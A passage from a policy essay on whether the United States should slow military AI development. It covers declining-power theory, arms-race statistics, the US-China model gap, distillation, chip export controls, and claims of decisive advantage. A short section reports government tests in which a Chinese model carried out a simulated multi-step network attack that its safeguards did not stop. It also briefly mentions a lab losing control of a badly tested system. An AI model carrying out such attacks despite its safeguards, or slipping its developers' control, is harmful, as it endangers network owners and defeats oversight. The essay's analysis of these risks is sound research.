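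MacDonald and Parent returned to the subject in 2018 with a book, *Twilight of the Titans*, and a revised set of 16 cases from nine great powers. *衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (Ma Xiangbo, 2020), a review in a Chinese strategy journal, explains that they graded each decline by how much a state's share of the great powers' combined output fell in the five years after it dropped in rank. A fall of less than 2 percentage points was mild, 2 to 4 was moderate, and more than 4 was deep. They expected a state in mild decline to reform mainly at home and one in deep decline to give up commitments abroad as well.

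*What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (Defense One, 2018) reports a comparison of declining states on six measures, including military spending, new alliances and the hostility of disputes. The results broadly fit the theory. Most of the states retrenched promptly and in proportion, and rivals did not generally treat them as easy targets, but recovery was still "less likely than not".

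Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 fit the pattern badly. Both were unusually belligerent for declining powers, though neither started a preventive war. They are also two of only three cases since the Second World War, which makes the results harder to apply to nuclear powers.

Kyle Haynes and William Thompson both responded to the original article in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). Haynes challenged its reliance on economic output. According to Zelikow's *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), MacDonald and Parent replied that output is an objective measure, that the alternatives don't carry over from one period or country to another, and that their critics accept the main argument. Thompson's own earlier research ranked leading powers by their share of new industries and their naval reach. Those measures would suit a study of technology better than total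 output does.

The output measure misses a lot. It shows no decline for either the United States or China, even though China's Great Leap Forward starved tens of millions of people. Zelikow points out that China became more aggressive during that disaster, attacking India and completing its break with Moscow. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and sought better relations with Washington. He would rather collect every period in which a great power seriously debated its own decline. He expects the results would still support MacDonald and Parent, even if this tripled the number of cases.

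Zelikow's most troubling example is Russia, which lost a war to Japan and went through a revolution in 1904–05. It gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled old quarrels with Britain and recovered quickly. In 1912 it began a military build-up that was due to finish in 1917. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power contributed to the crisis of July 1914. Powell uses his model to warn about this kind of sudden shift in power.

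Other critics doubt that we can learn much about the United States from these cases. Castro, in *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?*, notes that only one of the original 18 involved the world's leading power, while others involved powers as minor as West Germany in 1967. Unlike a middle-ranking state, the leading power can't rely on a stronger one. Defense One adds that Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 later cases and Germany the rising one in eight. Britain's six declines are not independent tests, and the set may mostly describe British and German habits.

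### Cutting back while still racing

None of these studies measures what happens when a state gives up a single technology. MacDonald and Parent conclude that Britain retrenched more thoroughly in 1908, one of their book's detailed cases, than it had in the 1870s. Yet a year later it agreed to build eight new capital ships. Castro explains that Britain was pulling back in the Americas and elsewhere so that it could concentrate on Germany. The United States could likewise leave the Middle East and spend the savings on military AI, or it could pause one AI program while its total defense budget grew.

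If rivals usually don't attack a great power that loses economic rank, then canceling one program probably won't provoke an attack either, unless that program was itself deterring the rival. We can't tell from an average across 16 or 18 cases which programs have that effect.

Averages also hide the worst outcomes. The book closely examines two deep declines, Russia from 1903 and France from 1925. Each country retrenched less than the theory predicted and later suffered major defeats. Russia avoided deep reform at home, and France couldn't build alliances strong enough to contain Germany.

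Haynes later proposed that a declining state should withdraw earlier where a friendly state can take over, and faster from regions that matter less to its security. In *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent had reservations about the details but called the work "real progress". By analogy, a democracy could drop a weapon more safely if an ally kept building it.

### When rising powers prey on weaker ones

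Joshua Shifrinson studied the same power shifts from the rising state's side. A rising state may try to weaken the declining state further, which he calls predation, or try to prop it up. In *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (2018), he argues that the choice depends on whether the declining state would make a useful partner. To be useful, it must be well placed to help against another great power that threatens the rising state, and it must have a chance of recovering and enough people at home who favor cooperation.

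The declining state's military strength then determines how hard the rising state pushes or how much it helps.

| | Declining state has a strong military | Declining state has a weak military |
|---|---|---|
| Useful as a partner | Limited support | Full support |
| Not useful as a partner | Gradual pressure | All-out effort to end its great-power status |

*Partnership or Predation?* (Shifrinson 2020) tests this on American and Soviet policy toward Britain after 1945 and on American policy toward the Soviet Union in the late Cold War. The United States haggled over loans to Britain while Britain still looked strong, then provided Marshall Plan aid and later a military alliance after British power collapsed in early 1947. In the 1980s, the United States pressed the Soviet Union mainly through arms build-ups and lopsided arms control. After the revolutions of 1989 undermined the Soviet military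 position in Eastern Europe, the United States pushed a united Germany into NATO.

The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads at that point. They protected it from invasion but didn't save its position in Europe. A democracy that gives up conventional weapons because it has nuclear ones risks a similar outcome.

Experts dispute how Shifrinson reads these cases. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, doubts that Stalin was ever propping Britain up, because he was also demanding a share of Italy's former colonies and a base on the Turkish Straits, both at Britain's expense. She also cites an account by Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice in which President Bush was trying to help Gorbachev succeed, though Zelikow and Rice worked for Bush at the time and so have a stake in that version. More broadly, Larson objects that a state's behavior often doesn't show whether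 it is preying on a rival or pursuing some unrelated goal, much as Jervis had difficulty telling greed from fear.

If Shifrinson is right, giving up a technology is dangerous when it turns a strong military into a weak one and the rival has no use for the restrained state as a partner. He thought in 2018 that China had reasons to limit its pressure on the United States, because it also had to worry about Japan, India and Russia, but that the United States would have to change its strategy drastically to take advantage of this. Even if China turned predatory, he expected American military strength to keep it cautious. That strength came partly from a lead in advanced military technology, so his optimism would no longer be justified if the United States gave up that whole lead through restraint.

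### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrowed, started a long statistical debate about the consequences of arms races. In 1979 he examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Arms races preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of countries in a war separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, wrote that later analysis had cast "very serious doubt" on the result. In 1983, Paul Diehl merged pairs that belonged to the same dispute and counted only mutual build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up beforehand.

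Findings also depend on how long after an arms race researchers look for a war. Downs and colleagues reproduce Samuel Huntington's list of eight arms races that did not result in war. The list includes France and Germany from 1874 to 1894, Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912, and Japan and the United States from 1916 to 1922. All three pairs later fought each other in a world war. In 1997, Susan Sample reexamined the disagreement between Wallace and Diehl and found that many disputes that had not escalated at once were followed by war within five years. The link between arms races and war was much weaker in the nuclear age.

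Studies that begin with disputes have a deeper selection problem, because they leave out arms races that prevented a dispute from starting. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. The racing pairs have ten disputes, eight of which become wars. The other pairs have 40 disputes, and eight of those become wars too. Someone who looks only at disputes will find that 80 percent escalate after an arms race and 20 percent without one, even though both groups fought the same number of wars.

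Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by studying pairs of rivals, whether or not they had a dispute. They found that disputes and wars were both more likely when rivals were in an arms race. This is better evidence against the view that racing keeps the peace, but it doesn't show that racing causes war, since states also arm when they expect to fight.

This evidence also doesn't show what happens when a democracy holds back alone. Diehl's study and the one by Gibler's team both looked for build-ups on both sides. Their comparison groups therefore mix cases where both rivals held back with cases where only one did, and supporters of competition worry about the second situation.

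### Does backing down invite the next challenge?

Like proponents of the deterrence model, the political scientist Robert Gilpin worried about credibility, and he thought retrenchment was risky because it signals weakness. MacDonald and Parent reply in *Twilight of the Titans* that a commitment is like a check, which is worthless without money in the account. If a state maintains commitments it no longer has the means to honor, its rivals will notice before long.

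Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which covers crises before the First World War, found that governments tended to attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances and didn't assume it would retreat again. Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

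Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged this view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Using statistics on disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argued that studies of crises start too late, because a reputation for firmness has its effect mainly by preventing crises. The same kind of selection problem affected the early research on arms races, and it makes the statistical finding hard to dismiss.

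But these studies are about states that backed down in a confrontation. A state that quietly decides not to build a weapon hasn't necessarily made a threat or broken a promise. The risk to its reputation is probably greater if it has promised the weapon to an ally or cancels the program while a rival is demanding it.

### Would voters accept holding back?

Democratic restraint can't last long if voters turn against it. An Ipsos survey of 28 countries around the end of 2020 found that about three in five people opposed the use of autonomous weapons. But in survey experiments reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz showed that Americans' opposition depended on how the situation was described. They were significantly more willing to support developing the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more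 willing to support using them if this would protect American troops.

A Brookings poll of about 2,000 American internet users in 2018 found a similar pattern for AI in general. Thirty percent thought the United States should develop AI for warfare, and 45 percent thought it should if adversaries were already doing so. Opposition fell from 39 percent to 25 percent. Even then, supporters were not a majority, because so many people were unsure.

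News of a Chinese breakthrough might push opinion toward competition, but other information can push it toward restraint. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 about AI competition with China. People who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed more strongly with cooperating to avoid one than with investing more in military AI. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that Americans' support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on how error-prone they believe these weapons are compared with human-operated ones. A bad accident might therefore shift opinion toward restraint.

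These experiments are better at showing which arguments persuade people than at predicting what a country will do. Respondents answer in minutes, and nobody has to pay for the weapon or fight a war. Researchers also tell them as fact that a rival is building the weapon. Real voters hear conflicting claims about whether a rival is building it, often from people who want the contract to build it at home, and a government may not know the truth for years.

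### How each side reads the other's arming

In a study published in 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in the United States and China to test whether ordinary people think as the security dilemma predicts. They found evidence of this in both countries, where people tended to see more hostile motives in the other country's military actions than in similar actions by their own. The public in either country may therefore be suspicious of a military build-up that the other's government regards as defensive.

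Public opinion has less direct influence on military policy in China than in the United States, and Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how China's leaders would interpret an American pause in AI. It does show that people can have the bias without access to secret intelligence or a military budget to defend.

A related study by Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, *The Price of Peace* (2020), tested whether people change their minds about a rival when it gives up something valuable. They asked Americans about Iran and the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear program. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had needed the least reassurance, so the concessions widened the gap between hawks and doves. Soviet officials seem to have split in a similar way over Bush's nuclear cuts in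 1991, when several suspected a trick and Gorbachev did not. If Chinese officials split the same way over American restraint, its effect would depend on which of them were in charge.

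## How much does a lead in military technology or AI buy, and how long does it last?

China can exploit American restraint only if the lead the United States gives up is valuable and takes time to regain. Political scientists have at least three accounts of how a technological lead turns into power, with different implications for AI.

### Why inventing a weapon first may not be enough

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the country that invents a weapon often isn't the one that gains most from it. An innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or forces an armed service to reorganize. Britain put the first flat-decked aircraft carrier into service in 1918, but the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals saw carriers as scouts for the battleships. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies were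 well ahead in carrier warfare.

In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine and expected the length of any lead to depend on where the useful advances came from. If armed forces mostly adapted commercial software, their rivals could soon do the same, while software with purely military uses would spread more slowly.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli expect leads to last longer. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argued that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly, even with stolen blueprints. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 uses 1.7 million. Imperial Germany built its own dreadnoughts within a few years of Britain's first, whereas China worked for about two decades on a fighter to match the American F-22 and still struggled to build an engine as good. Spies also can't easily steal much of the know-how,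 because it exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it from failed prototypes.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about economic strength, on which military strength eventually depends. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology benefits the country that spreads it through the most industries, usually over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power. The Americans had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another.

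For AI, Ding's theory implies that a lead of a few months in the best model matters less than how many companies and military units use a good one. The Gillis' theory seems to fit AI models badly, since Chinese labs have repeatedly matched American models within months. It may still fit the weapons that contain them, because connecting a model to sensors, radios and missiles, and making the whole system work while an enemy jams it, is more like building a jet engine than training a chatbot.

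Horowitz's theory explains how a country can lead in AI models and still be second to field them. Suppose Arden, the invented democracy, is seven months ahead of Brask in AI models. If Arden's navy needs 18 months to put a new model into service and Brask's needs nine, Brask's sailors get an equally good model two months before Arden's do.

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical machines. By Ding's reasoning, China has made the better bet, though its firms may simply be emphasizing what they can do with fewer chips.

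### How far behind are Chinese models?

On September 26, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that some people say two years.

Most independent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Trump's figure therefore fits only the widest gap on record. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at "six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

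The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, scores models on ability and tasks on difficulty, then uses the gap between the two scores to estimate a model's chance of solving a task. CAISI (2026) rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

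The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, it scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private result is probably the better guide.

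| Who made the estimate, and of what | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, AI in general | September 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI, best public models | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |

Other comparisons use percentages, which can be misleading. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a Stanford estimate that the best US and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported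 scores of 47 and 65 on another index, a gap of 28 percent. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and the index's method had also changed. Small percentage gaps can also hide large differences, since a model that solves 98 percent of tasks fails half as often as one that solves 96 percent.

Even a lag measured in months is less exact than it seems. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap should take about seven months to close. In 2026, however, it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight points behind closed models but only four months behind. Progress comes in jumps, so just after a jump a follower can be far behind in ability but only by a few months.

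Public release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which brings its estimate of the gap to about nine months.

### What a rival can do from seven months behind

In July 2026, British and American government testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

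This is a large gap, but Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no human defenders, so a real network would have been harder to attack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in another test, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

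A lead in hacking helps a defender only if the defender uses the extra months to repair its systems, and that time has been shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released the year before.

### Who has the chips

The gap is much wider in the chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones.

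China can't soon fill this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

China has other strengths, including many engineers and about twice America's electricity output. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these do little to close the gap at the frontier. Electricity can't replace missing chips, though it does make inefficient chips cheaper to run. Most of the Chinese researchers who went to America have also stayed. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

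### How followers catch up

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that. The difference may explain Trump's figure, which is close to the lead the United States would have if China couldn't copy.

One way to copy a stronger model is distillation. A developer sends it a huge number of questions or programming tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the expensive trial and error. Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

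Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, says those labs are close behind only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that Washington is treating as theft. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation campaigns are serious but can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about six and a half months, but bases this on few experiments.

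American labs have started to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most valuable part to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But when a model writes software, many of its commands run on the customer's computer, where the customer can record them. A Chinese lab can train on those commands and test whether the resulting code works, so programming will probably be the hardest skill to protect.

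Theft can end a lead even faster. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first one in August 1949, partly because spies had passed on the American design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied that failure of secrecy and concluded that even security like that at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory would leave rival AI teams close behind. An AI model is a set of files, so it is easier to move than a bomb factory. A thief who copied the files would have the model at once but would still need chips to run it for many users.

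Followers also benefit from what others publish or sell. Most leading Chinese labs release their best models openly, so a third country with enough chips can be only months behind the frontier without training a model itself. American labs can learn from these releases too. ChinaTalk notes that training data and practice tasks often become much cheaper a few months after the leading labs buy them.

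### Have export controls worked?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Officials had refused most applications, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required them to consider each case on its merits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times.

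Many better chips have reached Chinese companies in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would provide about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

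Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. For about a year, American rules left it unclear whether their overseas subsidiaries could buy advanced chips. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that, according to an industry source who spoke to Reuters, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached these subsidiaries. New guidance in May 2026 settled the question but let existing data centers keep using their chips. Other companies rented computing power abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP thinks such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

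The rule of November 16, 2026, targets these rentals. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the limit is less than 0.05 percent of the country's total. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they file reports.

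Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license, so the full effect won't show until 2027. One early sign is that the Chinese lab Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that if distillation also becomes harder, the gap could grow to nine months.

Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful". Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks DeepSeek's progress raises questions about their usefulness, since Chinese researchers have learned to use domestic chips well. The controls have probably limited China's supply of chips more than they have slowed its models, because Chinese labs could partly make up for scarce chips by copying other labs' models through distillation. If the new defenses against distillation hold, the chip shortage should slow Chinese models more. The controls also give Chinese companies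 a reason to buy from Huawei, which may weaken America's position in the long run.

### What militaries have actually fielded

The gap between AI models shows little about military strength, because militaries differ in how well they use the models they have. The best evidence of American use concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find targets in images and other data. A senior technology official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that such software had helped pick out targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024. Mishra and colleagues write that NATO now uses a version of Maven.

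The Pentagon's record with autonomous weapons is weaker. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over this work, and Replicator's shortfall is a reason to doubt that the group's huge budget request will quickly put weapons into service.

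Most public evidence about China consists of announcements and research papers. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model to drive itself. Mishra and colleagues describe how researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate battle simulations. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers with ties to the Chinese military are working on distillation, including ways to avoid detection.

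None of this shows how much AI Chinese units use. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, judged that Chinese models could already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that power demands and delays had kept the military from deploying them widely. China's military is secretive, so it may have more in service than outsiders know. It also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so even its commanders are unsure how well its systems would work.

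Ukraine has tested AI against an enemy of comparable strength. During the campaign to retake Kherson in 2022, Ukrainian software for combining intelligence helped find Russian positions for long-range strikes. Engineers later gave some drones software that can steer them to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

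That is a big improvement, but it hasn't given Ukraine a lasting lead. In 2024 Russia began using a simpler answer to jamming, flying large numbers of drones on long fiber-optic cables, and Ukraine was doing the same within about a year. Both sides build these drones largely from commercial parts, and the quick copying fits Horowitz's theory that cheap technology spreads fast when it doesn't require a new kind of army.

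In Gaza, Israel used two AI systems, Lavender to identify suspected militants and Gospel to suggest buildings to bomb. In 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military denied that the system identifies terrorists and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the report is right, AI greatly increased the number of targets Israel could attack. But Israel was already much stronger than Hamas, so the war doesn't show whether AI would decide a conflict between equally strong sides.

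### Could AI let one country dominate the rest?

Some people think a lead in AI could become far more valuable than this suggests. They worry that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI can do AI research, many copies working together could fit a decade of progress into a year or less. If progress sped up tenfold for the leader alone, a seven-month head start would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades helped an American-led coalition crush Iraq's army with few losses of its own. He thought superintelligent AI could overcome nuclear deterrence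 by finding submarines and mobile missiles and destroying them with swarms of tiny drones.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the first country with superintelligence might be able to avoid nuclear retaliation, for example by making submarines easy to locate or by building much better missile defenses. They expected rivals to sabotage an AI project before it produced superintelligence, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

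In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI could let a country attack a nuclear power safely. The attacker would have to destroy or disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at nearly the same time, or intercept whatever survived. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each launcher.

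The chances may not be independent, though. A cyberattack on the rival's command network might disable every launcher at once, so it is more worrying than a hunt for individual missiles. But a single unexpected decoy or backup radio could save many launchers.

Submarines are probably the hardest targets. The sound of a quiet submarine fades into the noise of the ocean, and better software can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor. The attacker would have to spread sensors over huge areas of water, which would take time and might alert the rival. The rival could respond by adding decoys, making its submarines quieter or keeping them in waters it can defend.

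Mobile missiles are easier to find than submarines, but Aschenbrenner's own example shows how hard they can be to destroy. During the Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a survey for the US Air Force later found no proof that they had destroyed any. Satellites and drones are much better now, and AI can search their images far faster than people can. But a defender can still use tunnels, decoys and jamming, and can use AI to plan when and where to move its launchers. The Pentagon estimates that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030, so an attacker will have more to find.

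Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage will be possible. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who finds it unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI, because too many technical conditions would have to hold. These replies are persuasive about weapons that engineers understand today, but weaker against the claim that superintelligence would invent something nobody has thought of, because no one can test that claim. But a leader who relied on such an invention couldn't fully test it either, and the country could lose its cities if the leader was wrong.

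The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was the closest thing so far to a decisive advantage. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and little desire for another war. An AI that could speed up weapons production might remove the shortage of bombs but not the reluctance to fight.

Even so, a lead in AI could matter a great deal below the nuclear level, for example by getting a state better terms in disputes, as in Fearon's model. If American AI made a Chinese landing on Taiwan more likely to fail, it would strengthen deterrence by denial without threatening China's survival. Giving up such a lead would be a real loss, even if no country could use AI to dominate the rest.

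## What might happen if the United States slowed its AI development?

The United States could lose its lead in AI by slowing down, but how soon depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose it is seven months ahead of a rival. If the rival keeps up its pace and the United States stops work completely, the lead disappears in seven months. If the United States instead continues at three-quarters of its old speed, the lead lasts 28 months. If both countries pause together and keep their word, the lead need not shrink at all. So an argument against one of these policies may not apply to the others.

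### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, will decide which countries hold power. He fears that free countries won't survive if a dictatorship builds it first. He also thinks a lead makes AI safer. A country that is comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to spend extra months on alignment while AI is improving fastest, but a country level with its rival would risk falling behind if it did the same. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he expected Washington to use its position of strength to set up an international safety regime.

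Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, puts more weight on alliances. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that support it. He opposes a unilateral stop, arguing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocracies would carry on if only the democracies stopped. But he accepts a somewhat slower pace if export controls protect the democracies' lead, because denying autocracies advanced chips could give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully.

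Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to have a lead partly so that it can use some of it for safety. In his remarks after the September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump spoke of the lead only as something to keep. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind, CBS News reported. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued that January, accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

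If China took the lead, it could decide who may use the best models and for what. Americans would also be exposed to Chinese mistakes. A Chinese lab that deployed a badly tested system might lose control of it, and the harm might spread beyond China.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first sets out two more arguments for it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The first argument is that if AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, delaying it would mean more deaths and less wealth. The second is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow their work too.

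Much of this rests on an old theory of peace. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the case for racing, traces the theory to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He held that a clear imbalance of power prevents war, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A simple mathematical model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead leaves room for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

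A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

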